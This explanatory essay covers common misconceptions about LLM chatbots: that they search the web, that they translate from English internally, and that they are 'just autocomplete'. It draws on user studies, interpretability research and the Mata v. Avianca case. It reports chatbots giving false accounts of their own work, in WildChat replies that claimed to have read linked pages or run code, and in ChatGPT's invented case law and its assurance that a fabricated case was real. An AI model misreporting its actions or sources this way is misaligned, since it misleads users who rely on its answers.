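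This chatbot did search the web, so users were right to talk about search, but they misunderstood the rest of how it worked. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, which also discusses the study, reports that users commonly expected fixed rules, such as a decision tree or a database lookup, to control what the chatbot did. They also expected its replies to reflect what it had retrieved rather than its training. The blog post adds that users were highly confident in some incorrect replies, and that many judged quality by simple signs such as length. Sixteen users wanted more detail about the system's reasoning, but only 11 of them opened the details when the chatbot offered them.

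The same model can run with search in one product and without it in another, so the model's name is not enough to determine whether a reply involved a search. The reply's wording is also poor evidence, because a model can generate "I checked the website" without having received any page. A search notice displayed by the product is better evidence, and so are links if someone opens them.

Few of the people in the news interviews regularly checked the linked pages. They tended to treat the presence of links as proof of accuracy, and judged the reply by how much they trusted the sites named. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". An Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library" that picks up information people have stored. Some asked for only "verified" or "evidence-based" sources, which may lead to better pages but doesn't ensure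 that the reply matches them.

A few people did check answers against sources. One person in India habitually opened the links, read the articles in full and compared them with ChatGPT's summaries, which were mostly right but sometimes left things out. Another, who worked in law, had found made-up facts about court cases in a chatbot's answers and now checked such claims in books and with Google. More often, people tried to verify an answer by asking a second chatbot the same question. This can expose a random error, but not one that both chatbots took from the same outdated page.

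The opposite belief, that a chatbot knows nothing after its training, has become unreliable too. Lin points out that SAGE's policy in April 2026 warned that a model's knowledge might be incomplete because its training data stopped at a particular year. That is true of the model's weights, but it may not limit an answer if the product retrieved newer information.

### A chatbot beside a search engine

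In March 2023, when few people had used a chatbot that could search, Capra and Arguello (2023), in *How does AI chat change search behaviors?*, gave ten university students a split screen. The left half was an ordinary search engine with results from Bing, and the right half was a chatbot built on one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. Whenever a student typed a search, the system also sent the same words to the chatbot. The chatbot received the conversation and a short formatting instruction, but not the search results.

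The students used the screen to learn about osmosis, choose measures for comparing shares, and research income disparity in the United States. Afterwards the researchers asked them where they thought the chatbot's answers came from. Four described a link with the search results. One assumed the chatbot used the same kind of sources as the search engine, "just sort of summarized". Another was fairly sure some of the investment advice came from articles in the results. A third compared the chatbot's answers with the short answer Google sometimes shows above its links. Two students said they had no idea.

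The resemblance the students noticed was probably real. The model's training text would have included many pages like the ones Bing returned, and common advice about shares is much the same everywhere. The students were wrong about how the information reached the reply, but their guess was sensible given what was on the screen.

Although the students believed in this link, most said they did not fully trust the chatbot, and many complained that it gave no sources. One said that accepting an answer would mean "taking this engine's word at face value". But some trusted it more when it agreed with what they already knew, and one who was short of time began copying its answers straight into their notes. Capra and Arguello ran the study and wrote it up within weeks, and only one of them analysed the interviews, so it is best read as an early record of how the belief can arise.

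### Asking an offline chatbot to read web pages

WildChat is a public collection of more than a million conversations with a free chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot could not open links, run programs, produce images or remember earlier conversations. Its settings are public, so researchers can tell with confidence when a user asked for something it could not do.

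*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* examined 11,429 English-language conversations that contained Python code. Language models flagged those that might involve a mistaken expectation, and at least one researcher then read each flagged conversation. Removing duplicates and conversations in other languages left 754, of which 450 fitted at least one of eight categories.

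| What the request assumed about the chatbot | Example of a request | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| It can read a web page or other live source | Look at a website that explains a function | 221 |
| It works out sums as a calculator does | Compute an integral | 85 |
| It can run a program | Run this code and test whether it works | 84 |
| It can produce images, plots or sound | Draw a picture of a function | 62 |
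| It remembers earlier conversations | Repeat an instruction from a previous chat | 8 |
| It can act on the user's own computer | Copy the code to the clipboard | 7 |
| It knows about software newer than its training | Update code for the latest version of a library | 6 |
| It obeys a command to wipe the conversation | "clear" | 5 |

Nearly half of the 450 conversations involved web access. Users gave the chatbot links to software manuals and told it to learn from them, or asked for a program to extract data from a page whose layout the chatbot could not see.

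The 450 conversations are about 4 percent of those screened, but this is not the share of users who held a false belief. The true number of such requests is higher, because the first screening will have missed some and the researchers kept only categories they could recognise clearly. But some people may have copied a whole homework question without considering which parts a chatbot could do.

The replies often did little to help users find this out. Only 138 of the 450 conversations (31 percent) contained an explicit statement such as "I cannot". The share was 63 percent for images and other non-text output, 36 percent for running programs, 26 percent for calculations and 25 percent for web access. The researchers searched for set phrases, so they missed milder hints. Their definitions also excluded users who seemed content to receive code instead, which somewhat raises the figures for images,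 programs and calculations.

Other replies read as if the chatbot had done what the user wanted. One began "Here are some key points from the linked website" but described a different method from the one on the page. Another described reviewing a file on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A user who asked which of eleven numbers added up to 389 received a program and its supposed output. The two combinations in the output added up to 389, but they included a 6 and a 14, which were not on the user's list.

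Some users noticed this. One linked an article about combining forecasting models, got a summary of something else, and asked what the chatbot was talking about. Many others said nothing, and the logs can't show whether they believed the reply or gave up.

People were also more likely to repeat a request for web access than a request for an image. Treating each internet address as one user, the researchers found that 26 of the 144 users who asked for web access did so in more than one conversation, while none of the 62 who asked for images or other non-text output did. The belief in web access may have lasted longer because a made-up summary of a web page looks like a success to anyone who hasn't read the page, whereas a missing picture is obvious. The researchers note that people who were plainly refused may instead have stopped using the chatbot and so disappeared from the logs.

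### The "super search engine" in court

The best-documented case of someone acting on this belief is *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in New York. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes the events. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, an international treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing.

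Schwartz had practised in state courts for about 30 years, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family. At a hearing in June 2023, he testified that he had "falsely assumed" it "was like a super search engine".

The record includes Schwartz's prompts. He first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and it produced a reply that supported this but cited no cases. He then asked it to "provide case law in support", and later to "show me more cases". ChatGPT produced summaries and excerpts of decisions that no court had made. On 1 March, his colleague Peter LoDuca filed a document that relied on them.

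Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Schwartz had looked for one of them himself, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and had not found it either. At the hearing he explained his reasoning: "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere. Maybe it's unpublished." A case missing from other databases would not be alarming if ChatGPT were a search engine with unusual reach. He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it generated a reply that the case was real and was in the big legal databases. Someone who believes ChatGPT looks answers up might take that reply for a second check of the records, but it was only more generated text.

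The invented decisions are hard to explain as lookups that went wrong. One of them cited *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* as a 2008 appeals-court ruling in volume 516 of one series of law reports. The real *Zicherman* is a 1996 Supreme Court decision in volume 516 of a different series, so only the name and volume number were right. The opinion in *Varghese* listed three real judges, one of whom sat on another court. Another invented opinion cited itself as a precedent. A faulty database might return the wrong case, but it would return a real one. A model that generates likely text from fragments of legal writing can easily produce mixtures like these.

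It is less clear how much of Schwartz's account to believe. He gave it at a hearing about whether he had acted in bad faith, where an honest misunderstanding would have helped him. Castel rejected his claim that he still could not imagine ChatGPT inventing several cases until an order of 4 May. By then Schwartz had read Avianca's objection, failed to find *Varghese*, and understood from the court's April orders that Castel could not find the cases either. He also gave conflicting explanations of why he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and sanctioned them and their firm.

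Schwartz may still have begun with the belief he described. His prompts fit it, although a person might type the same words to a human assistant. A detail in his written declaration fits it too. Recalling the moment when he realised that something had gone badly wrong, he wrote that there must be a major flaw in "the search aspects" of ChatGPT, so even then he was describing a faulty search engine.

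Courts have since found invented citations in hundreds of other filings, but readers cannot tell from a false citation what its author believed about chatbots. The author may have known that chatbots make things up and skipped the check to save time, or may have taken the citation from someone else's draft. LoDuca, who signed the March filing, had not used ChatGPT for it and did not know that Schwartz had. He testified that he read the document for style and did not look up any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, his colleague of more than 25 years.

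## Does a language model translate internally?

Chatbots answer Finnish questions in Finnish, although Finnish makes up only a small part of the text on the web. Some people conclude that the model works out the answer in English and then translates it. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) asked computing students at a Finnish university why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. Some students answered that the model fails to translate English results into Finnish. Pope and Tedre class this as a misconception, along with the belief that the model searches the web.

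In 2023 the Estonian broadcaster ERR published the claim that the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) quote this as typical of what many people, including researchers, assumed, and then test it.

The belief can mean at least four things:

- The chatbot runs a separate translation program on the question or the reply.
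- The model writes a complete answer in English, which the user never sees, and converts it.
- While the network computes each token, the numbers inside it pass through a stage that is closer to English than to other languages.
- The model writes its intermediate reasoning in English, although the reply is in another language.

Each of these could be true without the others.

### A separate program or a hidden draft

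Developers can run prompts through a translation program before passing them to a language model. Wendler and colleagues cite several experiments that got good results by first translating prompts into English. Whether a chatbot does this depends on the product, and a company could add the step without telling anyone.

A language model doesn't need a translator to work in several languages. Wendler and colleagues ran Llama-2, an open model from Meta, and it translated French words into Chinese using only its weights and the prompt. About 90 percent of its training text was English and only 0.13 percent was Chinese, but with two trillion tokens in total, that was still about 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese.

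When a language model replies in Finnish without writing any reasoning first, it generates Finnish tokens from the start, without a finished English draft to translate. English could still play a part in the network's layers as they compute each token.

### Looking into the middle layers

Wendler and colleagues looked for English there using the logit lens, a method that a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It reuses the network's final step. After the last layer, the network takes the list of numbers at the final position and multiplies it, number by number, by a stored list for each token in the vocabulary. The sum of the products is that token's score, or logit. Each token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its score.

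The list at the final position has the same length after every layer. Researchers can therefore apply this step to a list from the middle of the network, as if the network had stopped there.

In one example, Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 four French words with their Chinese translations, including "neige" (snow) with 雪 and "montagne" (mountain) with 山. The prompt ended with "fleur" and a space for the Chinese word, which should be 花, or flower. The method then has four steps:

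1. Run the network on the prompt and save the list of numbers at the final position after each layer.
2. Convert every saved list into probabilities, using the step that normally follows the last layer.
3. Look up the probabilities of 花 and of the English word "flower" at each layer.
4. Compare them from the first layer to the last.

The last layer correctly ranked 花 first, but in some middle layers the top token was "flower", even though the prompt contained no English.

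The pattern held for other words. In the largest Llama-2 model, which has 80 layers, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

| Layers | Probabilities | Version of the right word that is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Spread almost evenly over 32,000 tokens | Neither |
| 41–70 | Concentrated on a few tokens | English |
| 71–80 | Concentrated on a few tokens | Chinese |

An English word from the lens doesn't prove that the model is translating, because the lens can only give its results as tokens. If the middle layers represented a flower in a way that belongs to no language, the lens would still produce a word, probably an English one, because Llama-2 saw far more English than anything else in training.

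Wendler and colleagues found signs that much of what the middle layers hold is not about words. They measured how closely the layers' lists of numbers line up with those for the vocabulary, on a scale where a typical token scores 100 percent. Lists from the middle layers scored about 20 percent, and the score rose to only about 30 percent at the end. The lens misses whatever doesn't line up, which may include information about the context and the language to write in. The researchers conclude that Llama-2 works internally with concepts biased toward English rather than with English itself.

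Other methods find less English in the same numbers. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared the logit lens with two alternatives on models of 7 to 9 billion weights. One alternative, the tuned lens, first adjusts a middle layer's numbers to resemble those of the last layer. The other, which doesn't convert the numbers into words, records where they tend to lie for texts in each language and then checks which language a new list most resembles. Compared with the logit lens, both alternatives pointed more to the languages of the task and less to English.

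The logit lens may still be right. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because its training pushes every result toward the output language, which would hide any English stage. Bayazit and colleagues say they can't determine which method is right, because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly.

### English or shared concepts?

Researchers have also changed the numbers to see what happens to the output, but they still disagree about how to describe the middle layers.

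In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that models make their main word choices in a space centred on English. They first applied the logit lens to whole sentences. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, English words appeared for "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun), but not for grammatical words such as "du" and "le". They then counted how often this happened in text from four models. In Mandarin, English equivalents appeared in the middle layers for 71 percent of words with Gemma-2-27B, 69 percent with Mixtral-8x22B, 55 percent with Llama-3.1-70B and 41 percent with Aya-23-35B. Gemma was trained mainly on English and Aya on 23 languages, so the training mix probably explains part of the difference.

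Schut and colleagues also ran an experiment that, unlike these counts, doesn't depend on the lens. They took the difference between a model's internal numbers for sentences about a topic, such as animals, and its numbers for other sentences. Adding this difference to the model's internal numbers during a new run pushes it to write about that topic. When the model was writing in a language other than English, a difference taken from English sentences generally steered it better than one taken from sentences in the output language. If the middle layers were fully language-neutral, the language of the examples should hardly matter. But the result could also arise simply because a model trained mostly on English represents English sentences more precisely, which would give a cleaner difference.

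Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, argue instead that models represent concepts independently of any language. They copied internal numbers from one run into another, the technique with which Lincroft and colleagues got a model to place the Colosseum in Paris. One prompt asked Llama-2-7B to translate the German word for book into Italian, and the other asked it to translate the French word for lemon into Chinese. They copied the numbers at the final position from the book run into the lemon run, one layer at a time:

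| Where the copy was made | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| First 12 layers | The Chinese word for lemon |
| Next 5 layers | "limone", Italian for lemon |
| Last 15 layers | "libro", Italian for book |

In the second row, the copy changed the language but not the concept. The network must therefore determine the output language before the concept. It could still store a separate version of each concept for every language. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the numbers for one concept across several languages and inserted the average. If the versions were separate, averaging them should have garbled the concept. Llama-2 instead translated better with the average than without it, and six other models gave similar results.

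Anthropic's researchers take a position in between. Their *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that largely the same internal patterns were active when Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, completed sentences about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In the technical version, published in Transformer Circuits Thread, the researchers replaced the pattern for "opposite" with one for "synonym" that they had found with an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. The replacement had to be about six times its normal strength, so the experiment doesn't establish how much the model relies on this pattern in ordinary use.

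In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared patterns for "large" still connected more directly to the English words than to the French or Chinese ones. The researchers describe English as the "default output".

Models can form these shared concepts without English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained a small 12-layer model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Its middle layers still developed patterns that were active in all four languages. The experiment can't show whether a model trained mostly on English will lean toward English, and Harrasse and colleagues accept that it may.

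Both sides find that languages share much of the processing in the middle layers, and that the specific language shows up mostly near the end. In models trained mainly on English, the shared part probably leans toward English, and this lean seems to weaken as the training text becomes more varied. Other papers sometimes leave out these qualifications. *LinguaMap* (2026), for example, sums up the earlier work as an internal "English-thinking" phenomenon, which is close to what ERR printed.

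### When the last step fails

A model may have the right concept in its middle layers and still produce the wrong word. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this accounts for much of the poor text models write in less common languages. It comes closer than any other research on this subject to what the Finnish students suggested.

One study tested two models, Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on translating 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages (108 language pairs). It used the logit lens to check whether a correct translation appeared before the last layer in any language other than the source. If one did and the final output was wrong, the study attributed the error to the last step.

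Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model has the right word at some earlier layer for 75 words out of 100. It outputs 35 of those correctly and gets the other 40 wrong, along with the 25 for which it never had the right word. The last step therefore accounts for 40 of the 65 failures, or 62 percent.

The last step accounted for more than half of the failures in 65 percent of language pairs for Aya and 78 percent for Llama. When Llama translated from Spanish into Marathi, that step accounted for 91 percent of failures. When Aya translated from Telugu, it often failed at an earlier step, apparently because it failed to identify the meaning of the word it had to translate.

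The method probably makes the last step look somewhat worse than it is. A middle-layer answer counts if it is right at any of many layers and in any of dozens of languages, while the final answer is checked only once, in one language. The test also covers only single words, and Bafna and colleagues don't claim the result holds for other tasks. In a smaller test with a 70-billion-weight version of Llama, the middle layers did about as well as before and the final answers improved, so larger models may be better at the last step.

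Even when the last step fails, the model may not be translating from English. English made up only 31 percent of the correct middle-layer words in Aya and 49 percent in Llama, and most of the rest were in other widely used languages. The prompts always gave their instructions in English, which may have raised both percentages.

Models can also have trouble with a language in their first layers. Harrasse and colleagues found that Arabic words often split into many small tokens, and that their models used the first few layers to put the words back together. A reader who sees an odd sentence in Arabic can't tell whether the early or late layers caused it.

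### The language of written reasoning

When a model writes out intermediate reasoning before its reply, researchers can check the language simply by reading the text.

Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, gave open models mathematics problems in eight languages and told them to reason and answer in the language of the problem. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, from the Chinese company Alibaba, never reasoned in Arabic on the Arabic problems and used English instead. Yet in every language, at least 90 percent of its final answers to the hardest problems were in the requested language, so someone who read only the answers would not have noticed the English.

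A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, changed language when the problems got harder. It reasoned in Bengali on 98 percent of the easiest Bengali problems but on less than 2 percent at the next level. Its accuracy still rose slightly, from 47.5 to 50.9 percent. In Swahili, accuracy rose from 4.5 to 35.7 percent with a similar change of language. Shafique and Marchisio suggest that the model solved more problems by moving to a language it handled better. But it didn't translate back, and nearly all its final answers at that level were in the wrong language too.

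The reasoning is not always in English. *HealMed* (2026) examined HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical model. All seven of its visible reasoning texts for Thai questions were mostly in English, while it reasoned mostly in Japanese on Japanese questions. The sample is tiny, but it shows that one model can treat two languages differently. According to *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), models also fall back on Chinese.

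Developers can influence this. The same paper describes Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1, two models whose training included a reward for not mixing languages. It also cites a project that trained a model to reason in German, French, Italian and Spanish with little loss of performance.

Reasoning in English can help a model answer questions in other languages. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages, models did at least as well when told to reason in English as when the instructions and reasoning were in the language of the question. The most capable models gained less from English.

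The written reasoning doesn't contain the whole computation either. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, made models reason in the language of each problem, then cut the reasoning off early and asked for the answer. In English, French and Chinese, the largest model solved about a fifth of primary-school mathematics problems with no written reasoning, but early correct answers largely disappeared on competition problems. The model's layers approached the answer in much the same way in all 11 languages tested, broadly matching the pattern in English. A model can therefore write its reasoning in French while doing part of the computation in layers shared across languages.

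Most of these results come from models with public weights. When a commercial chatbot hides its reasoning, users usually can't find out which language that reasoning is in.

### Judging the belief

A chatbot could use a separate translation program, but a good reply in Finnish is not evidence that it does, because language models can write Finnish without help. A model that replies immediately does not write a hidden English answer first. A reasoning model may do something close to this, working out a solution in English, out of the user's sight, and then replying in Finnish. Even then, the same network generates both texts, and it doesn't have to translate the English sentence by sentence.

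There is good evidence that internal processing is closer to English in models trained mostly on English, but not that it takes place in English. It is also well documented that several open models write out their reasoning in English before replying in another language, depending on the model, the language and the difficulty of the question.

The Finnish students' explanation therefore resembles a hypothesis that researchers take seriously. Bafna and colleagues also blame some errors on a failed step into the target language. But the students had not looked inside a model, and their explanation, as Pope and Tedre summarise it, starts with a result already in English. The experiments suggest something different, in which the network moves from partly shared concepts to a particular word each time it computes a token. (Some students may have meant English web pages, since "results" could also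 refer to a search.)

Someone who believes that every Finnish answer is a translation might assume that asking in English would get them a more reliable original. They might also blame translation for an invented fact that would have been just as false in English. Asking in English does sometimes help, as in the Southeast Asian tests. But *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that GPT and Gemini models answered questions better in the original language than in English translation, in every language it tested.

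It is hard to say how common the belief is, since the surveys described above didn't ask about it and Pope and Tedre report only a combined count for students who mentioned translation or web search. A useful survey question would have to separate the four versions of the belief, because people who agree that a chatbot "translates from English" could mean any of them.

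## Is a chatbot an agent, or does it only predict the next word?

Besides comparing chatbots to search engines, people often describe them as agents that think about a question and decide what to do, or as "just autocomplete", a bigger version of the phone feature that suggests the next word. Experts use both descriptions too, and disagree about them partly because each combines several claims that can be true or false separately.

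### Lin's taxonomy

Lin tries to pull these claims apart with four distinctions:

- how developers train a model, and what the finished product can do
- the probabilities a model has learned, and one particular reply drawn from them
- information in the weights, in the context and in an outside store
- competence at a task, and agency in the sense of having beliefs, desires and intentions

Lin then describes six misconceptions. Each contains some truth but blurs at least one of the distinctions.

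| Misconception | What it gets right | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A language model is just autocomplete | Pretraining consists of predicting the next token | Later training and tools change what the product can do |
| Its output is the average of the internet | Pretraining favours common patterns | Bland replies mostly come from settings and fine-tuning, and other prompts bring out rarer text |
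| It only memorises its training text | It can reproduce some passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| It remembers everything about a user, or nothing | The weights stay fixed, and some products add a store of notes | What it keeps depends on the product |
| Fine-tuning is a removable filter on a neutral model | Many products also have separate filters | Fine-tuning changes the weights that hold the model's knowledge |
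| It thinks as a person does, or understands nothing | It does many tasks well without a body or a human-like mind | Skill doesn't prove that it has beliefs, and a lack of beliefs wouldn't make it unskilled |

Lin accepts that next-token prediction accurately describes how a language model generates text. It is a mistake, though, to infer from this what a whole product can do. GeneGPT, for example, connected an OpenAI model to public genetics databases and scored 0.83 out of 1 on a set of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. The model still produced one token at a time, but some of those tokens formed database queries, and the results were added to its context.

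Lin thinks current models have a good deal of the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, but none of the understanding that people get from living in the world with a body. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science tell authors that language models cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. Lin objects that this treats such thinking as all or nothing, and would rather ask which tasks a system does reliably.

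Two medical trials that Lin cites show why the narrower question is more useful. Nobody could have predicted their results from a yes or no answer to "Does GPT-4 understand medicine?" In the first, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with ordinary resources, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher. A later trial used the same cases, but the doctor and the AI assessed each one separately before the AI combined their views. Doctors then scored 82 to 85 percent, against 75 percent with ordinary resources.

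The taxonomy is less neutral about agency than about memory or training. Lin states as fact that models have no unified beliefs or intentions, though some philosophers dispute this.

### Where the slogans came from

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Much of the paper is about harm, including the biases models learn from web text and the difficulty of documenting enormous datasets. The phrase appears in a passage about why readers find sense in a model's output. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that people interpret language by working out what someone meant, even when nobody meant anything. They describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning".

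At the time, developers mostly used language models as parts of other software. In speech recognition, for instance, a model helped choose the most likely of several transcripts. In an interview, the linguist Emily Bender recalls feeling "on thin ice" when the paper discussed models that generate text for people to read (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025, *Unsafe AI for Education*). She says the verb "to parrot" is a better source for the metaphor than the bird, which presumably has an inner life. "Stochastic" means randomised according to probabilities, so the phrase never implied word-for-word copying.

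Other people used the phrase more loosely. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u", and Bender complains that the phrase became an insult, first for AI systems and then for people. The American Dialect Society chose it as the AI-related word of 2023. *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab*, a post on the blog Language Log, quotes an account of the vote which says that models "have been programmed to parrot back plausible-sounding synthetic text". The word "programmed" suggests that models follow rules written by programmers, which a third of Americans in the Searchlight poll believed.

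Lin is only partly right to blame the slogan's problems on this kind of detachment from its source. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) states that "no actual language understanding is taking place" and that generated text is not grounded in any model of the world. Anyone who uses the phrase to deny that models understand language is repeating the paper's claim.

The other famous image comes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) begins with a photocopier in Germany that saved space by storing similar-looking patches of a page only once. Its copy of a floor plan was sharp, but it labelled three rooms of different sizes as 14.13 square metres each. Chiang compares ChatGPT to a compressed copy of the web that keeps a hundredth of the data and fills the gaps with plausible text, so its inventions look as sharp as its facts.

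The comparison has a mathematical basis. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) shows that any program that predicts text can also compress it, and vice versa. If adding a certain character makes a compressed file only slightly longer, the compressor has in effect given that character a high probability. A week after Chiang's essay, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow argued in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) that Chiang had chosen the wrong kind of compression. Fortnow compared training to removing the water from orange juice, with the water standing for the randomness in human writing. Generating text adds randomness back and gives some version of the original. Fortnow's analogy fits the weighted random draw better than a blurred picture does.

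Some of Chiang's claims have not held up. He wrote that a user looking for an exact sequence will never find one, but models do reproduce famous passages. He also used arithmetic as evidence that models only approximate what they have read. GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, got about 10 percent of five-digit sums right and apparently failed to carry the 1. Anthropic later found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does have a method for adding 36 and 59, though not the one taught in schools. One path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit exactly.

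Chiang also said the analogy would stop applying once models produced text good enough to train new models on, a condition that people who repeat only the title leave out. Anthropic now includes text generated by other models in Claude's pretraining, so the condition has at least partly been met.

### What "it predicts the next word" gets right

"It predicts the next word" is a good short explanation of a chatbot for someone new to the subject. It is true of every step, including those in which the model writes hidden reasoning or requests a web search. It also keeps people from imagining that a person writes the replies or that the chatbot retrieves them from a store of answers.

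It also explains why a false answer can read as well as a true one. The loop that produces "1818" can also produce "1816", and no step checks the sentence against the facts unless the product includes one. Someone who knows this can expect invented books and court cases as well as wrong dates, and has a reason to check the answers.

Bender goes further, saying that if a model's output is true, "that's by chance". She dislikes the term "hallucination" partly because it suggests that a model is mostly right and sometimes slips, when it is always producing a likely next word. Her conclusion goes too far. A model that gives "1818" a probability of 0.99 does so because its training text was largely accurate about *Frankenstein*, and this is also why it will be right nearly every time. That a model predicts the next word means its fluent text may be false, but not that it is true only by chance.

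### Training past prediction

In pretraining, a probability of 0.78 for "1818" is an estimate of how often that token would come next in similar text. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of replies that people or programs score highly. For a mathematics problem, the score may depend only on whether the final answer is right. After this training, the model still gives every token a probability, but it is no longer estimating what some writer would have put next. The only text it could be predicting is its own, so "predict" is a slightly odd word for what it does.

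Refusals show the difference, because web pages seldom answer a question by saying that the writer doesn't know, yet Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku responds this way by default. When a question mentions a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other internal patterns suppress the refusal and the model answers. It declined to answer a question about the unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the patterns for known names, the model consistently made up the claim that Batkin plays chess. They think some ordinary hallucinations happen in a similar way, when a name is familiar but the model has learned nothing else about the person.

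### Planning beyond the next word

Even a perfect next-word predictor would have to take account of later words, although the phrase "next word" also suggests otherwise. Suppose that 70 percent of texts continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", 20 percent with "a bookkeeper" and 10 percent with "an auditor". The right probability for "an" is then 0.8, which depends entirely on the words that come after it. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) makes the general point that generating a document by repeatedly predicting the next token is statistically equivalent to generating the whole document.

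That is a fact about probabilities, which a real network might only approximate. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore looked inside five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. They count something as planning only if an internal pattern for a later word causes the model to produce both that word and earlier words that fit it. A model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may have a pattern for "Austin" by the time it reaches "Texas", but this doesn't count as planning because the model would have written "is" anyway.

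The two smallest models always chose "a" in sentences like the one about financial records. The largest, with 14 billion weights, correctly chose "an" more than 80 percent of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the patterns for words like "accountant", the models did worse on sentences that needed "an". When they made those patterns five times stronger in sentences a model had got wrong, the model did much better. Results on sentences that needed "a" hardly changed, probably because "a" is the usual choice and needs no plan. Smaller models could also work out that one dog was left in an arithmetic problem and still write "there are 1 dog".

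Anthropic found that a model planned further ahead, in a study intended to show that it didn't plan. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a poem, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model started the second line, its internal patterns for "rabbit" were already active, and it ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those patterns, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. Across 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time.

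TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported that this result ran contrary to the view that models are "merely sophisticated autocomplete machines". The result is evidence against the word "merely", but Claude still wrote the line one token at a time.

Other models do less of this planning. In Hanna and Ameisen's test with rhyming couplets, the Qwen models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom planned far ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that most open models, including one with 70 billion weights, hold information about the coming rhyme at the line break but don't use it from that position. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested models at least a hundred times smaller than its estimate of Claude 3.5 Haiku's size. Changing the numbers at the line break had no effect on the rhyme, but the same change at the rhyming word did. The paper also notes that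 Anthropic found patterns for a planned word in only about half of its poems.

*What's the plan?* (2026) did find weak signs of planning in even the smallest models it tested, and stronger signs in larger and fine-tuned ones. The disagreement may come partly from different definitions and methods. Some models clearly plan some words in advance, but that doesn't mean a chatbot plans its whole reply before it begins.

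### An algorithm nobody had written down

In October 2026 an internal Claude model solved a problem called 3-SAT, which shows how little the autocomplete slogan helps people predict what to expect. A 3-SAT formula has *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each give three options, such as "A is true or B is true or C is false". The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every condition. Trying every assignment takes up to 2 to the power *n* attempts, which is impractical for a few hundred variables.

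Cleverer methods reduced the exponent to a fraction of *n*. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that this fraction could never drop below some fixed value, so the worst-case time would always grow exponentially. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) reports that the hypothesis has been refuted. Anthropic published the Claude model's method as *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). For any fraction, however small, the method's exponent falls below that fraction of *n* once *n* is large enough. The algorithm also counts the assignments that work. The result has a formal version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

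Computer scientists had based many other results on the hypothesis. If a language model could only continue a discussion as its training text would, it would most likely have said that no such algorithm was known. A person who had learned only that chatbots "guess which words come next" would have had no reason to expect a correct proof, though they might have expected a fluent, wrong one.

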